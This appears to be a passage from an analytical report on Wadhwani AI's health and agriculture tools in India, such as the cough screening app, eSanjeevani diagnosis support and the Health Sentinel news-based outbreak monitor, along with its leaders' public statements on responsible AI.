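The institute also offers a version for the public, which has different risks. Wadhwani AI's *Cough for TB* describes an app for adults who are not already being treated for tuberculosis. Users register with personal details, enter their symptoms and cough at arm's length from the phone. This version needs an internet connection because the model runs on a server. The app tells users whether they are likely to have tuberculosis of the lungs and advises those with a positive result to see a doctor and get tested.

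The page is fairly open about the app's limits. The developers trained the model on recordings from health facilities, where people are more likely to be ill than those who try the app at home. According to the page, there may be undetected biases, which users should report. The page describes the app as meant for "selected geographies and demographics", but elsewhere recommends it to the general adult population of India. People using the app at home have no health officer to question a negative result, although the app advises them to see a physician if their symptoms continue.

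### Diagnosis support in eSanjeevani

eSanjeevani is the health ministry's telemedicine service. In over 93% of its use, a health worker at a local clinic connects a patient to a doctor elsewhere, according to IMPRI's *eSanjeevani*. The doctor depends on what the worker writes down, and those notes were often poor. An analysis of more than 60 million consultations found inaccurate, unstandardised symptoms and heavy use of free text, according to MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani*.

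The decision-support tool replaces the free text with a structured form. The worker chooses symptoms from a list, and follow-up questions depend on the patient's age, gender and earlier answers. A model then uses the completed form to suggest possible diagnoses to the doctor. *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani* reports that the developers found 29,000 distinct symptoms in old records and cut them to 115 for the first model. The list had grown to 300 by 2025. The tool covers 31 diagnoses, according to Wadhwani AI's *Smarter Telemedicine Consultations*.

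By March 2025, the ministry reported, 196 million consultations had used the standardised form, but only 12 million, or about 6%, had involved AI-recommended diagnoses. The number with AI-recommended diagnoses had been 4 million at the time of TheCSRUniverse's *Interview with Shekar Sivasubramanian, CEO, Wadhwani AI*. The number using the form reached 282 million in November 2025. IMPRI describes that total as consultations supported by the AI system, which greatly overstates how often a doctor received a suggested diagnosis.

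In January 2026 the institute said its health tools had reached more than 178 million people, well past the 100 million target Sivasubramanian set in 2022. The cough app and the treatment-dropout model have reached only hundreds of thousands, so nearly all of these people must have come through eSanjeevani, and the institute's contribution for most of them was probably an improved form.

A better form may be very useful to a doctor who can't examine the patient. But there is no known figure for how often doctors accept the suggested diagnoses, and the ministry says only that the suggestions "aided" the consultations. The preprint's abstract reports greater diagnostic precision but gives no measurement.

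The acceptance rate alone wouldn't show whether the tool's suggestions are correct, because a busy doctor may accept a wrong one. A better test would have independent doctors diagnose a sample of patients without seeing the tool's answer, then compare their diagnoses with those of doctors who had seen it.

It is also unclear how much of the tool is the institute's work. Sivasubramanian says the institute "co-created" it with the ministry. The ministry said in a reply to the Parliament of India that it had developed the tool itself, and described Wadhwani AI as giving technical support to three government centres for health AI.

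### An outbreak monitor that reads the news

The National Centre for Disease Control uses the institute's outbreak monitor, Health Sentinel, to find reports of unusual illness in the news. Official reports from clinics and laboratories are more reliable but often slow, so a local newspaper may report illness in a village first.

*Health Sentinel* (Pant, Grandhe and colleagues, 2025), a paper by institute and government staff, describes the monitor, which collects about 375,000 articles a day in 13 languages and keeps only their titles and short descriptions. One model discards articles that don't report a health event, such as advice on avoiding dengue. Another translates the rest into English. After further filtering by disease and place, a language model extracts the disease, the location, the number of cases or deaths, and whether that number is new or cumulative. The system then groups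 reports of the same event, leaving about 150 events a day for the centre's experts, who decide which need action.

Health Sentinel is an exception to Sivasubramanian's preference for narrow models. Pant and colleagues compared general-purpose language models with an older method on 1,005 articles that human monitors had collected. OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini performed best overall, finding at least one event in 92% of the relevant articles, compared with 70% for the older method. The model matched the human labels exactly only about 61% of the time, often missing an event when an article described several. That may be acceptable when an expert reviews the output, since a wrong case count matters less than a missed outbreak.

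The test results for Indian languages are probably too favourable. The first filter scored about as well in Hindi or Tamil as in English, but the team made its non-English datasets by machine-translating English articles. Articles originally written in Hindi or Tamil may be harder to classify. The team reports that the translation step sometimes garbles the names of diseases and places, which lowers performance on articles in Indian languages.

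The monitor's published counts cover different stages:

- Sivasubramanian said in the early interview that the system had published more than 1,200 events, of which field teams had confirmed 200 as outbreaks, or about one in six.
- The ministry reported more than 4,500 published alerts by March 2025. Krishna (2025), in *NCDC’s AI tool helped issue over 5,000 alerts*, put the total above 5,000 that November.
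- Pant and colleagues count more than 95,000 events found since April 2022, of which experts shortlisted over 3,500 as potential outbreaks.

It is unclear why the paper's shortlist is smaller than the ministry's earlier count of alerts. Under 4% of events were shortlisted because many were duplicates and experts often pass over diseases that are always present in an area or expected in that season. The most informative of these numbers is the 200 confirmed outbreaks, for which there is no known update.

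In 2024, the monitor found 96% of the events the centre published from the media, and manual scanning found the rest. This is the strongest evidence that the monitor is useful. Published events also rose by 150% compared with the years of purely human monitoring, and Krishna reported a 98% cut in manual work. The centre's staff clearly rely on the system, and would struggle to read 375,000 articles a day without it.

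But the monitor may catch fewer than 96% of outbreaks. If staff now do little searching of their own, they will find few events that it missed. Neither the staff nor the monitor can find an outbreak that no newspaper covers. The team has added 7,000 search terms and special crawlers for local news sites to reduce this gap, but places with few reporters will probably still generate fewer alerts.

The ministry also says the alerts reduced illness and deaths, but it gives no evidence for this. To support the claim, the centre would need to show that alerts reached districts before the ordinary reports did and that officials acted sooner as a result.

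### Pests, farm news and chatbots

The agriculture ministry adopted a similar news monitor, Krishi 24/7. It finds farming news in Indian languages, translates it, writes an English summary and sends it to the relevant division of the ministry. The topics fall into 18 categories, including pests, seeds, soil and erratic weather. Sivasubramanian told TheCSRUniverse that the system also links each report to the action officials take. Unlike a count of articles processed, that record could show whether the tool changes anything.

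The National Pest Surveillance System is more like CottonAce. Farmers use a phone app to identify pests in their fields, and state and national officials can monitor the results. In the interview, which took place before the system launched, Sivasubramanian said the ministry had chosen ten major crops and 15 pests and diseases that cause heavy losses.

He presented the system as an extension of CottonAce's success, citing the profit and pesticide figures from its 2020 pilots. Those figures are weak support even for CottonAce, and weaker support for the new system. Its task is harder than counting one kind of moth because it has to tell many pests and diseases apart on different crops, and farmers then need advice suited to each one. The number of photographs farmers submit wouldn't show whether the identifications were correct or the advice saved any crops.

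The institute was also working on two kinds of chatbot. One would handle farmers' complaints about government schemes, starting with PM Kisan, which pays farmers income support. The other would help advisers at the government's farm call centres find answers during calls. The second is safer because a trained adviser can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the farmer. It also works for farmers with basic phones, who Sivasubramanian says are still a large group. For the complaints chatbot, the number of complaints resolved would be a more useful measure than the number of queries, because a farmer who gets a useless answer may ask again.

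### The disease vulnerability map

One of the institute's health projects divides India into about 13 million tiles of 500 by 500 metres. Sivasubramanian told Business Standard in October 2026 that the institute assigns each tile data on disease, population, society and the economy. The institute then uses a set of models to identify the most vulnerable areas, and combines the tiles into villages, blocks, districts and cities. He said the map helps state and local governments target vaccination, prevention and treatment.

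The tiles are much finer than the disease data can be. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so an average tile has about 110 residents. At the national rate of 187 new tuberculosis cases a year per 100,000 people, a tile that size would have one new case about every five years. The models can't learn a tile's risk from so few cases, so they must infer it largely from features such as crowding or poverty, using patterns from larger areas. This method is reasonable, but it makes the map look more precise than it is.

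Sivasubramanian gave no accuracy figures in the interview. The institute could test the map in the same way as its treatment-dropout model, by fixing the predictions in advance, then counting how many of the next year's cases fall in the areas ranked most vulnerable. It would need to compare the result with a simple alternative, such as last year's case counts by district.

Uneven testing makes the map's rankings harder to check. Places with good clinics record more cases, so a model trained on those records may rate them as more vulnerable than places where illness goes undiagnosed. If officials then send more screening teams to the highest-ranked places, the teams will find more cases there and the map will seem accurate. To avoid this, the institute would need to screen some low-ranked areas just as thoroughly.

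## What the leaders say about responsible AI

Responsible AI usually means making AI systems fair, private, safe and accountable to the people they affect. The institute's leaders have talked mostly about one kind of fairness, which is whether poor people benefit from AI at all. They have said much less about what should happen when a model is wrong.

### Anandan and Garde on who benefits

In about 2018, Anandan said in a podcast interview, Emerj's *AI for Government and NGO Social Good Initiatives*, that AI mainly benefited the middle class and the rich. Everyone else relied on government and charities for health care, schooling and advice, so he wanted AI to reach people through them. He said it could help district officials focus on the right problems and guide front-line workers in villages with too few trained medical staff. He thought even speech translation between dialects would be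 useful.

He told Goyal in early 2019 that he preferred government because companies have little reason to serve the poor and, though governments do it badly, "nobody does it better". He also said that poor people "don't have the ability to understand and make trade-offs", so somebody has to do it for them. His example was education, but if the same were true of patients, their consent to a health app would mean very little.

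In the same interview he called the shortage of AI talent India's biggest challenge and the shortage of datasets "surmountable". Data has remained a problem for the institute. For example, the patient records used for its treatment-dropout model had gaps. Neither interview covers model bias, meaning errors that affect some groups more than others. The institute worked on this later, when it tried to correct the dropout model's weaker results for women and for some districts.

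Garde made only a brief statement on responsible AI. When he was appointed in 2021, he told People Matters that technology could bring about an "inclusive and equitable future" if people used it deliberately for social good. His plan to make large public programmes AI-ready could have made the tools safer, since poor records lead to poor predictions, but he announced no specific safeguards.

### Sivasubramanian on workers, trust and languages

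In an interview with TheCSRUniverse some time after April 2023, Sivasubramanian listed the obstacles to AI in farming, including distrust of the technology and unrealistic expectations of it. He said people need to know that the institute wants to assist them, not replace them. Most of its tools fit that description, because a doctor still makes the diagnosis and an expert still decides which outbreak reports need action. But the outbreak monitor reportedly cut manual work by 98%, so it replaced most of the routine reading. It is unclear what happened to the people who used to do it.

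In April 2025 he told Chintapali (2025), in *Pioneering AI For Social Good*, that city users understand that AI makes occasional mistakes, while for rural users trust and reliability matter most. He therefore preferred well-tested, explainable tools to cutting-edge ones. The standard of explainability is hard for some of the institute's own models to meet. For example, a health officer would struggle to say why the cough app flagged one person's cough and not another's.

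Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) includes his fullest statement on languages, which he made on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said the institute starts with at least 14 to 16 languages and wouldn't consider an application otherwise. He gave the outbreak monitor as an example and said it covers 16 languages, but the institute's 2025 paper on it lists 13, so the minimum is probably more of an aim than a description of current practice.

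He also said that a tool must give people something useful each time they use it, or they will see it as a burden. His example was the reading tool, which tells children which parts of a paragraph they read well and helps teachers group pupils by ability. He expected good models for less-used languages to take time, and wanted developers to keep communities involved with practical work in the meantime. In Dharamshala and Karnataka, for instance, the institute paid local people to help digitise Tibetan libraries.

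### Can traditional AI solve 70–80% of the problems?

In October 2026 Sivasubramanian told Business Standard that traditional AI can solve "more than 70-80 per cent" of India's social-sector problems without frontier models. The headline raised this to "over 80%" and dropped the word "traditional". Aryan's reprint nine days later has no percentage in its headline. The interview gives no method for the figure, list of problems or definition of "solved", so nobody can check it.

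It also conflicts with his other comment in the interview that technology is a small part of any solution and people and their circumstances are a large part of the work. If that's right, no kind of AI solves most social problems by itself. He probably meant that a narrow model is usually enough where AI can help.

The institute's tools fit that reading fairly well. Narrow models rank patients, count moths and classify coughs. Most of the exceptions involve language, such as the chatbots for farmers and the outbreak monitor, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But the institute chose many of its problems before capable language models existed, so it chose ones that narrow models could handle. A fairer test would take a ministry's full list of problems and find the simplest adequate tool for each.

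Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar procedure in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. Developers should first define what the task requires, then ask whether it needs AI, and only then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin. They argue that small models use less computing power and energy and are often easier to interpret and govern, but concede that an efficient system can still be unjust. Their white paper comes from IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI and its Wadhwani School, which Sunil Wadhwani launched, so it is not fully independent support for Sivasubramanian.

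Running cost is now the weakest argument for narrow models, because capable general models are quickly getting cheaper. At a hypothetical 30 cents a consultation, running a general model on all 282 million eSanjeevani consultations that had used the structured form by November 2025 would have cost about $85 million. At a tenth of a cent, it would have cost about $282,000, which would no longer rule out a general model. Narrow models also have a drawback, since each new task needs its own set of examples.

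Offline use is a better argument. Health officers and farmers can use the cough app and CottonAce without a connection. Offline use matters less for telemedicine or news monitoring, which need the internet anyway. Some general models also run on small devices now. At the institute's summit session, Aisha Walcott-Bryant, head of Google Research Africa, said that Google's smallest open models run on laptops and tablets and that people already use them in Africa (Digital Watch, *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change*, 2026).

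The best argument for narrow models is still that they are easier to check than chatbots, whose answers can be wrong in many ways. But someone has to check them and publish the results, and the institute is not known to have done this for the cough app.

Wassim Hamidouche of Microsoft told the session that general models also perform worse in languages with little text online, and that developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other major languages. He proposed adapting general models rather than building narrow ones. His team took openly available models, trained them further on data from speakers of Inuktitut, Chichewa and Māori, and reported a 12% gain in performance.

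Sivasubramanian's division between traditional and frontier AI leaves out this middle option, a cheap general model adapted to a language or a task. GPT-4o mini is close to it, as a general model that was never among the most capable. His claim is plausible for tasks such as counting, measuring and ranking, but cheap general models will probably become the better choice for more of the tasks that depend on language.

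### Deployment and reuse

Sunil Wadhwani explained in the most detail why technology is only a small part of the work. In Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships* (2026), also recorded on 20 February, he said the institute spent its first couple of years developing tools it was proud of, "and nothing happened". It now works with ministries from the first day and plans for large-scale use before it builds anything. It also fits its tools into systems that staff already use, such as Ni-kshay. Close to 100 people work on deployment.

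Anandan had said much the same in about 2018, when he told Emerj that the challenge was not purely technological and that government should be involved from the beginning. So the institute had the right idea early but took years to put it into practice.

Wadhwani's last lesson was that a tool must make life easier for the teacher or health worker, because orders from above are not enough. His main example from education, a reading tool, doesn't show this. One state made it mandatory for 3 million schoolchildren, so its wide use there is little evidence that teachers wanted it.

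He also said that the cough app had raised tuberculosis detection by 25% in the past year, well above the 12–16% that the health ministry reports. This can't be true of the whole country. By November 2025 the app had screened 162,000 people, and it flags about 17% of those it screens, or roughly 28,000. Even if all of them had tuberculosis, they would equal only about 1% of the 2.6 million new cases India has each year. He may have meant detection at the clinics that use the app. The difference also matters in Rwanda, Ethiopia and Kenya, where he said work was starting that month, because officials there will want to know what the app can do.

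Sivasubramanian sees reuse as the way to progress faster, and told Business Standard that it "converts AI from experimentation to engineering". The best example is Krishi 24/7, the farm-news monitor, which followed the health ministry's version. Software that collects and translates articles is easy to reuse, but accuracy doesn't carry over in the same way. A model that ranks areas by their risk of one disease needs a new test before anyone relies on it for another disease. Reuse is also an odd argument for narrow models, since general-purpose models are the most reusable.

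### Privacy and accountability

When TheCSRUniverse asked how the institute protects patient data, Sivasubramanian said it has a policy on data security and privacy, trains all employees in handling data and uses outside specialists to keep them up to date on cybersecurity. He said it applies the same standards in its collaborations. He didn't say how long the institute keeps data or who checks that staff follow the rules.

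In 2019, Anandan reassured officials that the institute was an Indian nonprofit and that the data stayed in India. That reassurance is another reason to avoid sending patient records to a foreign company's model, although the institute could run an open general model on Indian servers instead.

Privacy matters more as the institute gathers more data. At the summit Sivasubramanian said that all of the institute's work collects data as a by-product, and that the children's reading tool had produced the institute's largest dataset of spoken local languages. The children get feedback in return, which is fairer than only recording them, but giving feedback isn't the same as asking permission. A child whose school requires the tool can hardly refuse, and it is unclear what schools tell parents about the recordings.

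Sunil Wadhwani says the institute also helps ministries write data governance standards and trains senior civil servants in what AI is and isn't good for. This work may protect more people than the institute's internal rules do, because the ministries hold far more data. He said the institute is accountable for the technical side of a project and makes government accountable for much of the deployment. A summit panel on AI in schools, of which he was a member, concluded that developers and deployers share responsibility for harm, according to a summary by the Government of Goa. That is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't settle who would answer to a sick person if the cough app wrongly cleared them and the clinic then decided not to test them.

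The institute has also joined wider efforts on responsible AI, though taking part in them is not evidence that its tools are safe. Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit that brings companies, universities and charities together to develop guidance on AI, lists it as a partner on the page *Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Wadhwani AI)*. The undated page is on the Partnership's old website and names the institute's original five fields, so it probably dates from the institute's early years. In September 2024 the institute helped organise a discussion in Hyderabad on choosing problems and measuring impact, according to nasscom's *Panel on AI for Social Good* (2024).

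### How much error is acceptable?

The institute ran two sessions at the February 2026 summit, according to Wadhwani AI (2026). It co-hosted the first, a 17 February session on putting responsible AI into practice, with the IIT Madras centre that produced the frugal AI paper. The speakers included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Makarand Tapaswi, one of the institute's scientists. There is no known public record of what they said.

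In the second session, on small AI, the speakers disagreed about errors. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation, one of the institute's funders, asked who would board a plane with a 95% chance of landing safely. He wanted developers to work towards models that make no errors and whose reasoning people can audit. Antoine Tesnière, a French professor of medicine, replied that the fair comparison is with current care, which is far from perfect. Brey then cited a World Bank study of eight countries in which only 50% of diagnoses for five simple conditions were correct.

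Tesnière's standard is more practical, but it still requires a test, and no known published study has compared the cough app with the earlier symptom check.

Alpan Raval, the institute's chief scientist, who chaired the session, said that models often beat people on average but seem to fail less predictably. Tesnière agreed, and said that doctors and algorithms do best together. But unpredictable errors are hard for a doctor to catch, because staff can learn which cases a colleague tends to miss but may not know when a model is likely to fail. Keeping a person in charge, which the institute relies on in most of its health tools, is therefore only a partial safeguard.

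### The founders on AI policy and advanced AI

Romesh Wadhwani gave the keynote at a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) conference in Washington on 30 January 2026. IANS's *AI policy choices in coming years will shape economic growth, global power* reports his view that national policy choices in the next few years will determine economic growth, geopolitical power and social stability. He said AI was entering a phase of autonomous agents that plan, act and learn with limited human oversight. By contrast, most of the institute's tools leave the final decision to a person.

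The agenda in CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* lists Romesh Wadhwani as founder and chairman of SymphonyAI, so he was not speaking for the institute. SymphonyAI is a group of companies that sells AI to businesses, which gave him a commercial interest in the subject. He also sits on the board of CSIS, which hosted the event.

None of the three chief executives or two founders is known to have spoken publicly about the risks of advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people build weapons. Romesh Wadhwani came closest with his remark about limited oversight, but he was describing where the technology is going, and whether he sees that as a danger is unclear.
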